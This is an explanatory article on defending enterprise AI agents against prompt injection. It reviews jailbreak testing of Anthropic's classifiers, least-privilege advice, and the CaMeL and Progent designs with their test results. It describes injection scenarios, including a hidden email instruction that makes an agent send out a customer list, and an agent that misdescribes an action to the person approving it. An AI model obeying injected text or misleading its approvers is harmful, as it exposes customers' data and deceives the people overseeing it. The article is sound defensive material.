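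Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and found no universal jailbreak. The paper reports that the design adds about 1% to the computation required. The design refuses requests at a rate of 500 per million, a tenth of the false alarms that Check Point's advertised limit for Lakera Guard would allow.

The fall in cost is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few failures. At the oldest design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious failures on average. If failures occurred at random, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work for Anthropic, disclose that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the third design, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

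Preventing prompt injection in enterprises is a much broader task than blocking instructions for making a nerve agent. Very few people have a legitimate need for such detailed instructions, so a classifier can block them with little harm to other users. An injected instruction can direct an agent to do anything it is able to do, including things the company does every day. Anthropic also concentrated on attacks that work across many questions, but a thief may need only one email with the customer list attached.

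Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on a set of expert-level science questions, Claude's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. That matters to someone who needs reliable scientific help, but an agent needs little scientific knowledge to forward a file. Most companies couldn't copy the probe, the part of Anthropic's system that takes the least compute, because it needs access to the model's internal state.

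### Planning for the detector to fail

The NCSC's view that prompt injection may never be fully preventable also shapes its advice on design. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C argues that they can't fix it in a language model, and that companies should therefore reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do.

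This is a judgement about how current models work, and a new design could change it. But a company has to secure the models it uses today. David C says SQL injection led to a decade of breaches before safer defaults became common, and warns that the same could happen with prompt injection.

OWASP (2026) describes its August risk list as a practical guide for developers and security teams, based on thousands of real incidents. OWASP's main advice on injection, according to Infosecurity Magazine, is to restrict what the model may do and where its output can go. The OWASP GenAI Security Project has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce such limits while an agent runs.

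OWASP has better incident data for excessive agency than for prompt injection. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, OWASP based a quarter of its ranking on 7,714 incidents and the rest on experts' votes. Among the risks that changed rank, the votes and the incidents agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Limiting an agent's powers also reduces the harm from its own mistakes, so the benefit doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

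### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. An agent that summarises the garden shop's email needs to read the inbox, but not to send messages or open the customer list. If the shop removes those permissions, a hidden instruction to send the list to an outsider can't work, however the attacker words it.

The restriction has to be outside the model. SC Media describes OWASP's 2025 advice to use access tokens (digital keys) that each permit only certain operations, and to have the application's code control every function the model can request. Then, even if the model outputs a request for a forbidden action, the software won't carry it out.

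*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a separate list of risks for agents that plan and act on their own. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains the list's principle of "least agency", under which an agent should have only as much independence as it needs to complete a limited task safely.

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A shop wouldn't let a stranger open its customer list, so its agent shouldn't be able to open the list while reading a stranger's email.

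Red Hat describes a looser rule, under which an agent may have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send data out. The email agent could read strangers' messages and the customer list if it could not send anything or change any records. The rule depends on correct labels, and a safe source can become unsafe over time.

### Separating untrusted data from actions

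Some tasks need all three, as an agent may have to read a supplier's email, look up an order and send a reply. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) requires that once such an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zürich published in 2025, tries to meet this condition by using two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. If the shop's manager asks for a summary of the day's email, the steps are:

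1. A planning model reads the manager's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and shows the result.
2. The program fetches the 40 emails.
3. A second model, which can't use any sensitive tools, reads the emails and writes the summary.
4. The program shows the summary to the manager.

Separate software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and checks the company's rules before each tool call. The hidden instruction reaches only the second model, which can't send email or add a step to the program. The instruction could still make the summary false. If the manager had asked the agent to email the summary to someone, the instruction could also affect what the email said, so the company would need rules about which data may go to which recipients.

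Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks in which one agent directs four others. Across five models, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. One reason is that the planning model must write the program before it sees the data. If the manager says "do everything on my to-do list", the right steps depend on a list that the planning model isn't allowed to read.

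In a separate test with 949 attack cases for each model, CaMeL cut the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still worked all exploited the handover between agents. An agent treats a message from another agent as a trusted request, even if part of it came from an outsider, so CaMeL's guarantee for each agent doesn't extend to the whole group. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data separately, no attacks succeeded, but task completion in the first test fell by another 3.2 points on average. One member of the team helped develop CaMeL, and the test did not include attackers who adapted to the defence.

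*AutoDojo* did include them. CaMeL was the most effective of its ten defences overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent, which limits each tool call to what the user's task requires, reduced usefulness by at most 7 points. An adaptive attacker succeeded against it 7.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini.

These results may not apply to every kind of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) tested adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on agents that run computer commands, and neither measurably improved security. Progent reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable data. The CaMeL version was a partial copy that checked commands before they ran, so the test is weak evidence about the full design. It does show that a company can't expect a simplified version to provide the protection reported for the full one.

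Red Hat describes a similar approach in which a model without privileges turns outside text into a few fixed types of data. A supplier's email might become a product code, a quantity and a price, with no free text. The model that places orders never reads the email. A false price could still get through, and the agent might miss a useful remark, such as a warning about late delivery. Developers also have to design the data types for each application, which makes the method hard to sell as a ready-made product.

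### Human approval and outgoing connections

A company can require a person to approve actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. This works best when approvals are rare. If an agent requests 200 approvals a day and each takes 30 seconds to check properly, checking them all takes an employee 100 minutes, and the employee will probably start approving requests without reading them. The garden shop could require approval only for refunds above a certain amount, deleting records and sending attachments to new recipients.

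The approval request should show the actual recipient and attachment, taken directly from the tool call. An agent that has followed a hidden instruction may describe the action misleadingly, and a person who sees only that description could approve a theft.

Restricting outgoing connections limits what an attacker can do with stolen data. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends sandboxes, closed environments that limit the network services an agent can reach. A network rule can refuse every connection to an unapproved address without having to judge each message, as a product that inspects tool calls must. The rule has to cover every route out, including links and images that load automatically. It gives little protection if an approved service, such as email, can deliver data to anyone.

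### What to pay for first

The main argument for putting these controls before detectors is that they still work when the attacker finds new wording. Suppose the shop's agent can open 20,000 customer records and half of all injections succeed. An attack then exposes 10,000 records on average. A detector that cuts the success rate to 5% reduces the average to 1,000, but an adaptive attacker who raises the rate to 45% brings the average back up to 9,000. If the agent can open only the record of the customer it is serving, no attack can expose more than one record at a time.

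Red Hat compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which are a useful safety net but don't replace a secure application. It makes this comparison even though it helps develop and support guardrail software.

There are also good reasons to buy a detector first. A company can often add one to an existing application in a day, while separating data from actions may mean rebuilding the application and accepting that it will complete fewer tasks. Customers of a ready-made assistant can't redesign it. Copilot's users, for example, had to wait for Microsoft to fix EchoLeak. Limits on an agent's actions also don't prevent an abusive answer, a false summary or a jailbreak in a chatbot that has no tools, so checking the text may be the only practical defence against them.

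The easiest controls should come first in either case. Removing a tool that an agent never needs takes little effort and doesn't make the agent less useful. A detector is a sensible next step for the remaining risks, especially in a public chatbot. A design like CaMeL makes more sense for an agent that handles payments or large amounts of confidential data, where a successful attack could do far more harm than the lost tasks. If the remaining risk is still too high, David C advises that the job may not be suitable for a language model.
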